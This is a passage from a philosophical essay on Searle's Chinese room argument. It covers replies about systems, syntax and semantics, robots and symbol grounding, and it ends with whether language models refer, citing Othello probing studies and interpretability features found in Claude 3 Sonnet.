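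The physicist Roger Penrose, who sides with Searle, imagines a system the size of India. He finds it very implausible that people's work on the program should produce a "disembodied 'understanding'" that has no effect on their own consciousness. Cole had already challenged this sort of intuition in 1984 by imagining that each of your neurons was conscious, and aware of the chemicals it received and released to its neighbors. The neurons might find it just as implausible that their work produced someone who understood English when none of them did, but they would be wrong. The parts of a system may be poor judges of what the whole can do.

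However, we know that Cole's neurons are wrong only because we already know that we, the people they produce, understand English. We don't have that knowledge about a stadium or a nation. Cole's example removes one reason for denying that these systems understand, but it gives no reason to think that they do.

### Is a second mind an excuse?

Stevan Harnad's *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001) defends the memorization answer as decisive. Harnad starts from the computationalist's own claim that the physical details of a computer don't matter. If they don't, then all systems that run the same program must have the same mental states, so if one lacks understanding, they all do. Searle, having memorized the program, is a system that runs it without understanding Chinese. The computationalist can't object that Searle is the wrong sort of hardware, because she has already claimed that the hardware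 doesn't matter.

Harnad is right that computationalists can't make an exception for Searle. But his argument requires that no understanding at all arises when Searle runs the program, and Searle can report only that he himself doesn't understand. Harnad dismisses a second mind in Searle's head as ad hoc speculation, the kind that could save even creationism.

This is a little unfair. An ad hoc hypothesis is invented to rescue a theory from an awkward result, but computationalism implied from the beginning that understanding would arise wherever the right program ran, even if that meant a Chinese-speaking mind in Searle's head, which is a strange prediction.

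Harnad has a better point, which is that nothing in our experience suggests that memorizing a lot of meaningless rules would give a person a second mind. He concedes that Searle's argument is not a proof, but defends its conclusion as "the only plausible prediction based on what we know". He also concedes that the argument assumes understanding is conscious. Given that assumption, the prediction is reasonable, but we should not be very confident in it, because nobody has ever memorized a program remotely like this one.

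### Who has to prove what

Searle objected that the systems reply assumes what it ought to prove. The only reason he could find for thinking that the system understands Chinese was that it runs a program and gives the right answers, and his example was meant to show that this isn't enough. He added that if a mind requires only a program with inputs and outputs, minds will turn up everywhere. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that even his stomach would qualify, since someone could describe digestion as information processing. This second objection seems weak, because the systems reply attributes understanding to a system that converses fluently in Chinese, which a stomach can't do.

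The charge of begging the question is more serious, and some critics of Searle accept it, among them Copeland and Shaffer. Copeland therefore claims only that Searle's argument is invalid. Shaffer offers a replacement. He describes a possible world much like ours in which meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. He says that Searle's story doesn't rule out such a world, so the man's failure to understand can't show that syntax is insufficient for meaning.

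Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replied that Shaffer had misread the modal scope of a major premise (how far its claim about what is possible or necessary extends). If Nute is correct, Searle's argument doesn't contain the logical error Shaffer attributed to it. This doesn't help the systems reply, because Shaffer's complaint that its usual versions beg the question is separate.

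In imagining this world, Shaffer also seems to concede something to Searle. If the emergence of meaning is an extra feature of that world, there could be a world without it, where the same program runs and nothing understands. Strong AI would then be false in its strict form, which holds that running the right program necessarily produces understanding. Shaffer's suggestion protects only the more modest claim without "necessarily", and we would need evidence about the actual laws of nature to establish that claim.

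Whether the systems reply begs the question depends on what a critic uses it to show. Searle says he has shown that running a program isn't enough for understanding. A critic who answers that the system *might* understand, for all Searle has said, doesn't have to prove that it does, because Searle has to rule the possibility out. He can't do that by saying, as he does at one point, that the example contains two systems that pass the Turing test and only one that understands, since this assumes that the Chinese system doesn't understand. But a critic who says that the system *does* understand needs a positive reason to think so, and the room's fluent answers provide one only for people who already trust the Turing test.

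In his answer to Dennett's letter, Searle denied that he had ever argued from what the parts lack to what the whole lacks. He said his objection was that neither the man nor the system has any way of attaching meaning to the symbols. If that is true, it closes the gap in his inference, whether or not anyone memorizes the rules. If it is false, the gap remains, but that is not evidence that the system understands Chinese, just as the cleaner's failure to sell pyjamas to Korea is not evidence that his company has sold some.

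## Whether symbol manipulation can amount to meaning

Searle had a general argument that no system could get meaning out of symbols just by running a program, and it mentions neither rooms nor Chinese. He set it out in *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*. In the wording he was using by 1990, it goes roughly like this:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Minds have contents, which means that thoughts are about things.
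3. Syntax is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore programs are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

Searle denies both that running a program guarantees a mind and that having a mind consists in running a program. Those claims differ, because something can be sufficient without being constitutive. Rain is sufficient to make a street wet, but being wet doesn't consist in being rained on. In 1984, Searle's third premise was only that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

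Searle didn't think the premises needed much defense. He took the first to be true by definition and the second to be an obvious fact. When he wished for a cold beer, his wish was about beer, and a string of symbols in his head would not have been about beer unless it had a meaning. He called the third a "conceptual truth" that just states the difference between form and content.

Searle's first premise is too weak for his argument. A librarian can shelve books alphabetically by looking only at how the titles are spelled, but the titles still mean something. Likewise, a program's rules can ignore what its symbols mean without the symbols being meaningless. Georges Rey, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks people miss this "so often, it bears repeating". Searle could answer that the titles get their meaning from readers, but that is a claim about where meaning comes from,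 so his argument would then depend on the third premise.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Chinese room supports the third premise. But in 1984 Searle also used the premise to answer the systems reply, saying the system has no way to get from syntax to semantics. That is circular, because the room is evidence for the premise only if nothing in it understands.

It seems fairer to treat the premise as standing on its own. Melnyk, in *Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI*, reads the argument as one that doesn't seem to depend on intuitions about the room. Searle sometimes read it this way too, saying in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that his case rests on a "simple logical truth". People who doubt this supposed truth still need a reason to believe it, and the best reason here is that the same formal rules can fit several different meanings.

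### One set of rules, several meanings

Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) contains a tiny symbol system that shows this. It has three symbols, `p`, `q` and the hyphen, and there are two ways to produce a string:

- Write any row of hyphens, then `p-q`, then the same row again with one extra hyphen. This gives `-p-q--` and `--p-q---`, for example.
- Take any string you have already produced, and add one hyphen to the middle group and one to the last group.

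Starting from `--p-q---`, the second rule gives `--p--q----` and then `--p---q-----`. Most people soon notice that the strings look like sums. But other readings fit as well:

| Reading | A row of hyphens means | `p` means | `q` means | `--p---q-----` means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | How many there are | plus | equals | 2 plus 3 equals 5 |
| Subtraction | How many there are | equals | taken from | 2 equals 3 taken from 5 |
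| Multiplication | 2, doubled once for each hyphen after the first | times | equals | 4 times 8 equals 32 |

The first two readings are Hofstadter's. `p` means "plus" in one and "equals" in the other, but someone might object that both are the same fact of arithmetic in a different order. The multiplication reading avoids this objection, since 4 times 8 equals 32 is plainly a different fact from 2 plus 3 equals 5. On all three readings, every string that the rules produce is true, and every string of the same general shape that the rules can't produce, such as `--p--q-----`, is false.

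Under the same rules, `p` can mean "plus" for one user and "times" for another. The rules alone therefore don't settle what `p` means, and studying them can't reveal which reading is correct.

Logicians work on the same assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they first specify the symbols and the rules for combining them, and only then supply an interpretation. They need a separate proof to show that the rules always lead from truths to truths. Searle's third premise looks right for systems like these, which exist only on paper.

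### Does running the program change anything?

A computer that runs the pq rules differs from a page of pq strings because it does something. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, complains that Searle's phrase "program by itself" blurs this difference. A program lying on a shelf can't cause anything and can't even add 2 and 2, let alone think. Dennett suspects that people find Searle's argument convincing partly because of this obvious truth, which is irrelevant because supporters of strong AI claim that a *running* program can think.

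David Chalmers made a similar point in 1996 with a parody, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. Set out like Searle's argument, it goes:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. Therefore implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

The conclusion is false, though the premises look about as good as Searle's. A written recipe is just words, but a cook who follows it uses flour, butter and a hot oven, so we can infer very little about the finished dish from what the written recipe lacks. Searle's argument has the same problem if "programs" means written programs in his first premise and running programs in his conclusion.

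Searle has a decent reply to the parody, which is that a recipe names its ingredients. A cook who did the same steps with sand and gravel would not have followed the recipe or made a crumbly cake. A program doesn't specify any materials, so a machine made of beer cans could run it. In a 2010 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle points out that we can say which systems run the same program without mentioning what any of them is made of. That description leaves out whatever special powers the brain's biology has. If running the program is enough for meaning, meaning has to come from something that all these systems share.

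Searle thinks that machines running the same program share only a form. Chalmers, Block and John Haugeland think they share more. A machine that runs the pq rules must be built so that lengthening the middle group of hyphens lengthens the last group too, and so that a different starting string would have produced a different result. Every machine that runs the program has this causal organization, whatever it is made of, but a page of pq strings does not.

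Searle's third premise therefore has to become the causal claim that no such organization, however elaborate, is sufficient for meaning. That may be true, but neither the pq-system nor the definitions of "syntax" and "semantics" show it, so the revised premise is not a conceptual truth. Melnyk similarly argues that Searle assumes one particular account of what a program is and gives no good reason for preferring it. Dennett adds that in 1987 lawyers were still arguing over whether someone could patent a program or only copyright it, which depends partly on whether programs are purely formal.

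Margaret Boden went further, arguing in 1988 that programs already have a little meaning of their own. As the summary *Boden's Reply* explains, every program is procedural, because it takes in information and makes events happen that depend on it. Boden called this "a toehold in semantics", and said the semantics was causal rather than a matter of what symbols denote. On this view, an instruction to print a symbol means *print* because of what it makes the machine do. Haugeland similarly holds that we can't make sense of a computer as executing a program unless its processor responds to the instructions as meaningful.

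Procedural meaning probably exists, but it seems to be the wrong kind for understanding stories. One step in the small rule book for the Chinese room was to copy whatever comes after 点了. A machine that ran this rule would give the word "copy" a procedural meaning. But the characters 龙虾 are only what the machine copies, not an instruction, and nothing about the copying connects them with lobsters.

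Searle answered all these points by saying that the added causes are the wrong ones. Dennett quotes him distinguishing the brain's power to produce mental states from its power to produce the right outputs for given inputs. A robot could have the second power, Searle wrote, and still be "a total zombie", with no mental states. This works well against Boden, because a machine's ability to print 龙虾 at the right moment doesn't explain how the characters could be about anything. It is less convincing against Chalmers, because without an account of how the right causes produce meaning, Searle can't rule out that a program could organize them.

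### Meaning as a place in a network

Conceptual-role semantics offers one account of how causal organization could be enough for meaning. It holds that a symbol's meaning is its place in a network of inferences and other connections. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a computer state might represent a kiwi because of its links to "bird" and "flightless", and perhaps to images of typical kiwis. "Flightless" might get its meaning from links to "not" and to a representation of flying. If this theory is correct, premise 3 is false for any system whose symbols are connected in the right way.

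The theory works best for logical words. William Rapaport's "Semantics as Syntax", in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017), introduces a system of marks with no stated meaning. Three rules govern one of them, F2. You may write A from F2(A, B), B from F2(A, B), and F2(A, B) from A and B together. Anyone who has studied a little logic will guess that F2 means "and", and it is hard to see what else would be required for it to mean that.

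Even these rules fit another reading. If writing a string down counts as denying it rather than asserting it, F2 can mean "or". Someone who denies "it is raining or it is snowing" has to deny each part, and someone who denies both parts has to deny the whole. So the three rules give F2 the meaning "and" only if something else makes writing a string count as asserting it.

A larger network can rule out some unwanted readings, as a conceptual-role theorist might hope, but not all of them. Suppose we let the pq-system also produce strings like `--q--`. This means "2 equals 2" on the addition reading, but "2 taken from 2" on the subtraction reading, which isn't a statement, so the subtraction reading is ruled out. The multiplication reading survives, because on it `--q--` means "4 equals 4". Further rules won't remove every rival, because you can always make a new reading from an old one by systematically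 swapping what the symbols stand for and adjusting everything else to match.

The theorist can also reply that if a symbol's role *is* its meaning, then once we know the role, no further question remains about which reading is correct. This is consistent, but it doesn't give us the account we wanted, on which thoughts about kiwis are about kiwis, because the role alone doesn't distinguish kiwis from anything else that fits the same network. Some philosophers, including Block (1986), therefore combine conceptual roles with causal contact between symbols and the world.

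Rapaport makes the bolder claim that suitable symbol manipulation is enough for a system to understand a natural language, a view he calls syntactic semantics. He opens his article with Searle's question of whether anyone was willing to say outright that formal symbols are the same as meanings, and follows it with this thesis.

Rapaport defines syntax as relations among the marks of one system, and semantics as relations between two systems, the marks and what they mean. If a single mind contains representations of both, the relations between those representations are also syntax, even though the definitions seem at first to support Searle. Rapaport uses the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and who learned what words were when her teacher spelled "water" into one hand while water ran over the other. Some of her neurons fired because of the word and others because of the water.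 The connection she made was between these two groups of neuron firings. Because both were inside her own head, it was a relation within one system, which Rapaport defines as syntax.

This is an ingenious account of how someone could learn a word, but it uses "syntax" very broadly. Rapaport accepts that on his definition anything with related parts has a syntax, including biological neural networks and the world itself. Searle thinks brains cause understanding, so he could agree that the relations among Keller's neurons were enough for it, but he would deny that a program consisting of rules about shapes could provide it. And Keller's second group of firings represented water at least partly because water caused them, so what they represented depended on more than the relations inside her head.

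According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerome Wakefield accepts that a computational theory of meaning is a scientific proposal, to be judged by how much it explains, so intuitions about the room can't refute it. But in 2003 he objected that such theories leave meaning indeterminate, because a program's symbols can be read in more than one way. A symbol in the room's program that becomes active whenever a story mentions a hamburger could stand for hamburgers, or just for the Chinese characters for "hamburger". Every step of the program fits both readings, so the program doesn't determine whether the system is thinking about hamburgers or only manipulating characters.

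Wakefield's objection seems stronger than Searle's premise, because Wakefield doesn't assume that symbols have no meaning. He asks the computationalist to say which meaning they have. The computationalist could reply that human thoughts aren't perfectly definite either. That may be true in some cases, but a hungry person who wants a hamburger certainly wants the food, not the word "hamburger".

### Why correct answers are not enough

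Searle often treated his opponents as behaviorists, who think that a system understands Chinese if it behaves as though it does. In 1984 he offered behaviorism as one explanation of why anyone would believe that computers think. Functionalists do not have to be behaviorists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, behaviorism requires only intelligent behavior, while functionalism requires the right procedures to produce it.

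Block showed why the difference matters with a machine he described in 1981. Programmers would write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour, and the machine would store them all. When an interviewer typed something, the machine would search for a stored conversation that began in exactly that way and print the next line. After each new message, it would search again using the whole conversation so far, until the hour was up. The machine would give sensible answers to anything, but Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster because it would work nothing out.

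Nobody could build this machine. If the interviewer had a thousand possible things to say at each of twenty turns, the machine would have to store about 10<sup>60</sup> conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10<sup>50</sup> atoms. But behaviorism is a claim about what *would* count as intelligence, so an imaginary machine is a fair test of it.

A functionalist can agree with Block that the machine understands nothing. For functionalists, a belief is a state that combines with other beliefs and desires to produce new beliefs and actions. The machine has no such states. It never infers that a customer who ordered lobster probably ate it, because whoever wrote the conversations already made that inference. Even SAM, which looked up the missing step in its restaurant script, had more of the organization that functionalists care about.

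Rey made this complaint against Searle in "Searle's Misunderstandings of Functionalism and Strong AI" (2002). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he charges Searle with giving functionalism the "blackbox" character of behaviorism, as if only the answers mattered. On Rey's version of functionalism, passing the Turing test need not show thought, and understanding a language is not a matter of looking up replies in a conversation manual. He sketches what he calls a modest mind, which perceives its surroundings, draws conclusions, and makes decisions based on its goals and its picture of the world. It understands sentences by translating them into its own internal representations and back. To explain what such a system did, Rey argues, we would have to attribute to it the same states we attribute to a Chinese speaker.

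Searle called Dennett a behaviorist too. Dennett replied that by "behavior" he meant everything other people could observe, including what goes on inside a person, such as the behavior of their gut or RNA, and that in this sense biologists are behaviorists about gall bladders.

Rey is right that functionalism is not behaviorism, and a rule book that only matched questions with answers would be a poor test of functionalism. But Searle said that the man could run any program, including one that draws inferences and keeps track of goals, and Searle would still expect him to understand no Chinese.

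But the man in a sealed room can't give the system perception, however good his rule book is. Rey pointed out in 1986 that the isolated room is not functionally equivalent to a Chinese speaker who sees things and acts on them. He holds that a person's states get their meaning partly from how they are organized and partly from their causal relations to the world. Accepting this may save functionalism from Searle's argument, but it also means giving up strong AI.

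## Whether contact with the world supplies meaning: robots and language models

Most people know what "hamburger" means partly because they have seen, smelled and eaten hamburgers. The man in the room cannot connect the Chinese word with any such experience. The robot reply proposes to supply the missing connection by putting the computer in a robot with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms, so that it learns words much as a child does, by looking at things and handling them. Its symbols would then mean something because of their connections with those things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Boden, Dennett, Fodor, Harnad and Rey among those who have endorsed some version of this reply.

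The theory behind it is externalism about meaning, which holds that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, because the word was connected with elms through other people who could tell. In 1981 he described a brain in a vat whose nerves are wired to a computer that feeds it a virtual world. The brain might produce the sentence "I wonder whether I am a brain in a vat". But if its word "vat" has never been connected with vats, the word doesn't refer to them, and the brain isn't wondering what we would mean by that sentence.

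Externalism offers a way to answer Wakefield's question about whether a symbol in the program stands for hamburgers or for the Chinese characters for "hamburger". If hamburgers in front of the robot's camera regularly cause the symbol to appear, and the symbol guides the robot's arm towards them, these causal links support the hamburger reading in a way that the rules alone could not.

### More symbols for the man

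Searle replies by imagining himself inside the robot's head with his rule book. He receives more Chinese symbols than before. Some come from the television camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors in the robot's arms and legs, but he does not know this. He is still only matching shapes. He concludes that the robot has no thoughts about anything and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

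Searle's answer to the robot reply has the same gap as his answer to the systems reply, because it moves from what the man doesn't know to what the robot doesn't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which the robot is asked in Chinese what it sees. It might answer "My old friend Shakey", while the man, asked the same question in English by telephone, would complain about "these same four walls". If the robot went on a rampage and smashed much of Tokyo, the man wouldn't be guilty of anything, since he was only following his instructions. He doesn't see Tokyo, and perhaps no one does, but asking him can't tell us whether the robot does.

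Jerry Fodor raised a different objection in his 1980 commentary, *Searle on what only brains can do*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a computer could have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to it, and that connections running through a little man in its head aren't the right ones. It doesn't follow that no other connections would be right. If a friend watches a football match from a window and passes you notes about it in a language you can't read, a causal chain runs from the match to you, but you don't see the match. Nobody would conclude from this that seeing has nothing to do with causal chains.

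Fodor admitted that he couldn't say what the right connection was. Searle, replying in the same issue of the journal, thought no answer was possible. Suppose, he argued, that egg foo yung does cause the symbol for egg foo yung to appear in the room. If the man doesn't learn from this what the symbol means, the connection has added nothing. If he does, what matters is the new thought in his head, which is something more than the symbol and its cause.

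The first half of the dilemma assumes that any meaning has to be meaning for the man, which Fodor denies. The second half is better. Searle says that to interpret the symbol, the man would need some awareness of how it is related to the dish. This requirement is too demanding if it means knowing about causal chains, since a three-year-old who asks for milk knows milk but knows nothing about how the word came to be connected with it. Searle's complaint is that nothing in the robot knows egg foo yung even in the modest way the child knows milk, and Fodor's unspecified connection doesn't explain how something could.

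They also disagreed about where content comes from. Searle used the example of seeing a tree. Light from the tree sets off neural firings that end in a visual experience of a tree. He could have exactly the same experience with no tree there, and it would be a hallucination, but still of a tree. So he thought that what goes on in the brain determines what the experience is about, and the outside world determines only whether he really sees a tree. He said that even as a brain in a vat he could have all his present mental states, though most of them would be false.

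That is the opposite of Putnam's view, and the hallucination example doesn't show which view is right. Searle had already seen many trees when he wrote it. Externalists accept that someone can think about trees when no tree is present, and the example doesn't show that he could do so if neither he nor anyone connected with him had ever encountered one.

### Symbol grounding

Stevan Harnad gave the difficulty its usual name, the symbol grounding problem, in 1990. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that every definition leads to more characters. Someone who already had a language might eventually work out the meanings by drawing on what they knew about people and the world, as codebreakers have done with dead scripts. Someone who had to learn Chinese this way as a first language would never find out what any of the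 characters meant.

Harnad proposed connecting a basic stock of symbols directly to the senses and defining the rest in terms of those. A system that can sort horses from other things by looking at them has grounded "horse". If it has grounded "stripes" in the same way, someone can tell it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and it should recognize the first zebra it sees. It could learn most of its vocabulary from such descriptions, provided that they lead back to symbols connected to the senses.

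In his 2001 paper, Harnad separates two versions of the Turing test, T2 and T3. A machine passes T2 if it can correspond with anyone as a real pen pal could, for a lifetime if necessary. To pass T3, it must also do everything that people do with their bodies. He compares this with building an artificial duck, which would only have to quack correctly to pass T2 but would also have to waddle and swim to pass T3. Searle assumes that his room passes T2. Harnad grants this for the sake of the argument, though he has long suspected that nothing could pass T2 without drawing on abilities that only a body supplies.

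The distinction matters because Harnad's defense of Searle doesn't work for robots. That defense relied on the computationalist's claim that physical details make no difference, but they do matter for a camera. A program that simulates a camera takes in no light. Even if the man memorizes every rule the robot's computer follows, the camera is still outside him, so he can no longer say that the whole system is in his head. He could do the camera's job by looking at the scene himself, but then he would see the hamburger. The robot reply is stronger here than the systems reply, because the system in that reply was one the man could memorize completely.

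Harnad concludes that a running program can't be all there is to understanding but can be part of it, a position he calls ecumenical. He takes Searle to deny that it can even be part, which slightly overstates Searle's view, since Searle said only that nobody had given him a reason to believe it.

### What each side gives up

Searle pointed out that the robot reply "tacitly concedes" that cognition isn't only a matter of manipulating symbols. Its defenders have mostly accepted this openly, as Fodor did in 1980. In *The Mechanical Mind* (1991), Tim Crane accepts that neither Searle in the room nor the room alone can understand Chinese. He says meaning might begin to arise if the outside world had some effect on the room, but adds that thinking then can't be simply symbol manipulation.

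Engineers could record everything that a robot's camera sends to its computer during an afternoon in a restaurant, and play the recording to an identical computer in a cellar. Both computers would go through exactly the same steps. If meaning depends on contact with hamburgers, the two can differ in what they mean while running the same program on the same input. Defenders of the robot reply therefore have to accept that the program isn't enough, which is the first of the three conclusions that people in this debate tend to conflate. They reject only the third, that no machine can understand.

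Searle concedes that if a robot behaved like a human being over a wide enough range, we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with thoughts, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he says that once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behavior, we would think of it as an ingenious mechanical dummy.

It isn't obvious that we would, or should, stop believing that a robot has thoughts on discovering that it runs a program. Learning how neurons account for a friend's behavior wouldn't lead anyone to stop believing that she has thoughts, because the neurons explain how she manages to have them. Searle thinks a program can't explain thoughts in this way, but he needs his other arguments to show it.

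### How a language model produces a word

A language model's rules come from training rather than being written by hand. Its makers start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and have it predict how pieces of text continue. After each prediction, a training procedure changes the weights slightly so that the right continuation would have scored a little higher. After many such changes, the model predicts well, and people can use it to write.

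Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, follow a single token, a word or part of a word, through a language model. The model first turns the token into a long list of numbers, in effect a rough definition that ignores the surrounding words. The list then passes through a stack of two-part blocks. The first part, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "bank" shifts towards the river sense if "mud" and "fish" came before it. The second part combines the information gathered so far and adds associated information stored in the model's weights. Each block adds its results to the list. After the last block, the model converts the list into a probability for every token that could come next, picks one of the likely ones, and starts again with that token added to the text.

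A language model's computation is all arithmetic, so Searle's man could do it. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token. At one operation per second, he would finish the first token in a little over 6,000 years. Searle's argument applies even though training produced the weights, because the man can follow learned rules without understanding the symbols, just as he can with rules a person wrote.

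But the origin of the rules may matter to the externalist. People who already knew Chinese wrote the room's rule book. A language model's weights come from an enormous amount of text that people wrote about lobsters, bridges and each other. The model's only contact with lobsters and bridges is through what people wrote and, in many recent models, through pictures.

### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which usually concerns something other than language. In their example, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands joined by an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never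 seen anything on land, but it is excellent at finding patterns. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in place of the other.

The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can reply that this is a great idea, because similar replies have followed similar messages before. Then a bear attacks, and she telegraphs that she has only some sticks and asks what to do. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, and Bender and Koller think it would give itself away here.

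Bender and Koller's octopus example has held up badly as a prediction about what training on text could achieve, since current models give sensible advice about bears. One could reply on their behalf that the octopus had listened to only two people, whereas a language model has read what thousands of people wrote about bears, sticks and emergencies. That reply is reasonable, but it also means that failures of competence could never have established their main claim. If enough text makes up for never having met a bear, a model can give good advice about bears without any contact with them, and bad advice may only show that the model had too little text.

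Bender and Koller's main claim, about meaning, repeats Harnad's dictionary argument. It seems right that form alone can't fix what words refer to, because one set of rules can fit several readings, as with the pq-system. Those who have replied to Bender and Koller accept this but deny that a language model has only form to go on.

### Borrowing reference from other people

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), use an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Many people believe just one thing about Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, and they are wrong, because Richard Dedekind discovered them first. When these people say "Peano", they still refer to Peano and not to Dedekind. They got the name from others, who got it from others, in a chain that goes back to Peano. No speaker along the chain needs to have met him or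 to know anything true that would pick him out.

If people can refer to Peano without direct contact with him, a lack of such contact can't show that language models don't. Mandelkern and Linzen contrast the models with ants that happen to trace a sentence about Peano in the sand. The ants' sentence would mean nothing, because their trail has no connection with anyone's use of his name. The words a language model takes in do have such a connection, since they come from people who were using them to refer. The model therefore looks more like a speaker who has picked up a name in conversation than like the ants.

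This answers the octopus argument. The octopus has picked up "bear" from a community that uses the word for bears, and on Kripke's account it might refer to bears with that word while knowing almost nothing about them. But Kripke also required a speaker to *intend* to use a name for the same thing as the people she got it from, and whether a language model intends anything is about as hard a question as whether it understands.

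Reference obtained this way may also be too easy to get to matter. The man copied the characters 龙虾, on the slip he pushed back under the door, from a story by someone who was writing about lobsters. They have the right history, so by the same reasoning they refer to lobsters, but he does not know that they do. The words a photocopier produces have the same kind of history. Inherited reference determines what the words on the slip are about, but Searle asked whether anything in the room knows what they are about.

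### Reference through training

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look for reference in a model's internal states instead of in its words. They rely on a theory that explains representation by function. The heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts spread because they pumped it, so a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning. Similarly, a state inside a system can have the function of carrying information about a particular thing if the system came to have that state because it carried that information. The state then represents that thing, and misrepresents when something else sets it off.

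As Beckmann and Queloz summarize the argument, training counts as the right kind of history because it selects among internal states, keeping those that help and altering those that don't. If a state survived because it tracked the Golden Gate Bridge, activating it for the Brooklyn Bridge is an error, regardless of what any user thinks. Mollo and Millière conclude that a model doesn't need a camera or a body to refer to things.

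The weak point is what training selects for. The basic form of training rewards a model for predicting the next word, whether or not the text is true. If most of the text had described the bridge as blue, training would have favored states that led to "blue". So one might say that these states have the function of tracking what people write about the bridge, not the bridge itself. Mollo and Millière have a better case for the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, partly for accuracy. A rater who marks down a false answer is selecting for agreement with the world, at least when she knows the facts. It is hard to say how much of a model's inner organization comes from that stage, and most of its knowledge seems to predate it.

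A random number generator could, by coincidence, produce a file with exactly the same weights as a trained model. The two would run identically, but the accidental one would have no history of selection, and its words would not derive from human speakers. On Mollo and Millière's theory, and on Mandelkern and Linzen's, the trained model might refer to bridges while its twin referred to nothing, a consequence that defenders of these theories seldom discuss. The case resembles that of the recording in the cellar, except that the difference lies in history rather than in the camera. Both theories make meaning depend on something other than the program, so they imply, as Searle argued, that the program isn't enough.

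### A network that learned Othello

Whether anything inside a model refers is partly a philosophical question, but researchers can test experimentally whether it has an internal model of what its text is about. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with Othello, a game in which players place discs on a 64-square board and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. They trained a small network of the same type as a language model on lists of moves, with each move represented as one of 60 tokens. They gave it no rules, no picture of a board, and no hint that a board existed. It learned to propose legal moves, with an error rate of about 0.01 percent on games it had not seen, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network.

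They then trained "probes", small separate networks that predict the contents of each square from the numbers inside the main network. The best probes got 1.7 percent of squares wrong, compared with 26.2 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The probes' accuracy therefore depended on what the main network had learned, not just on the probes themselves.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check for this, Li and colleagues altered the network's internal numbers so that the probe's output showed one disc with its color changed, then recorded which moves the network predicted were legal. Compared with the legal moves on the changed board, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the alteration and 0.12 with it. The network was evidently working out its moves from something that functioned like a board.

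Later work has mostly strengthened the result, with one important exception. Li's team had needed fairly complicated probes, which left some doubt about the result. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that very simple probes were enough if they tested whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard reported in 2025 that seven language models trained on Othello all learned the layout of the board.

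The exception is *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. They further trained an Othello network to reconstruct the whole board and examined its mistakes. The wrong boards often allowed exactly the same next moves as the right ones, which suggests that the network tracks only as much of the position as it needs for its next move. In a second experiment, they trained a network on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they adapted it to predict the forces involved, it produced nothing like Newton's law of gravity. A system can apparently make excellent predictions using many rules of thumb instead of the single principle a physicist would use.

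So the Othello network has an internal model, though an untidy one, and meets the standard Schank had in mind when he said his program understood. We learn much less from it about reference. The rules of Othello would fit just as well if the board were rotated by half a turn, or if the discs were replaced by lights on a control panel. The network's numbers match the structure of the game and would match anything else with that structure. If they are about Othello in particular, that is because Li and colleagues took the lists of moves from Othello.

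### Features and circuits in larger models

Researchers have since looked inside models that people use. They can't interpret a model one neuron at a time, because each layer represents many more patterns than it has neurons, and each neuron takes part in many of them. Beckmann and Queloz describe the usual solution, which is to train a second network to rewrite the layer's activity as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. Each entry is called a feature, and many features correspond to something recognizable.

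In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found millions of features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to concepts, in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature became active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages and under descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". Pictures of the bridge also activated it. Other bridges activated it weakly, but it reached its highest levels only for the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked about its physical form, the model normally answered that it was an AI and didn't have one. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its beautiful orange color.

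The last step matters most because, as with the Othello board, it shows that the feature affects what the model says and doesn't merely accompany mentions of the bridge. Several philosophers now count an internal state as a representation only if it helps explain how the system does what it does, and this feature meets that condition. A second team found a feature for eyes that responds to the word in several languages and also to the colon in a typed smiley face.

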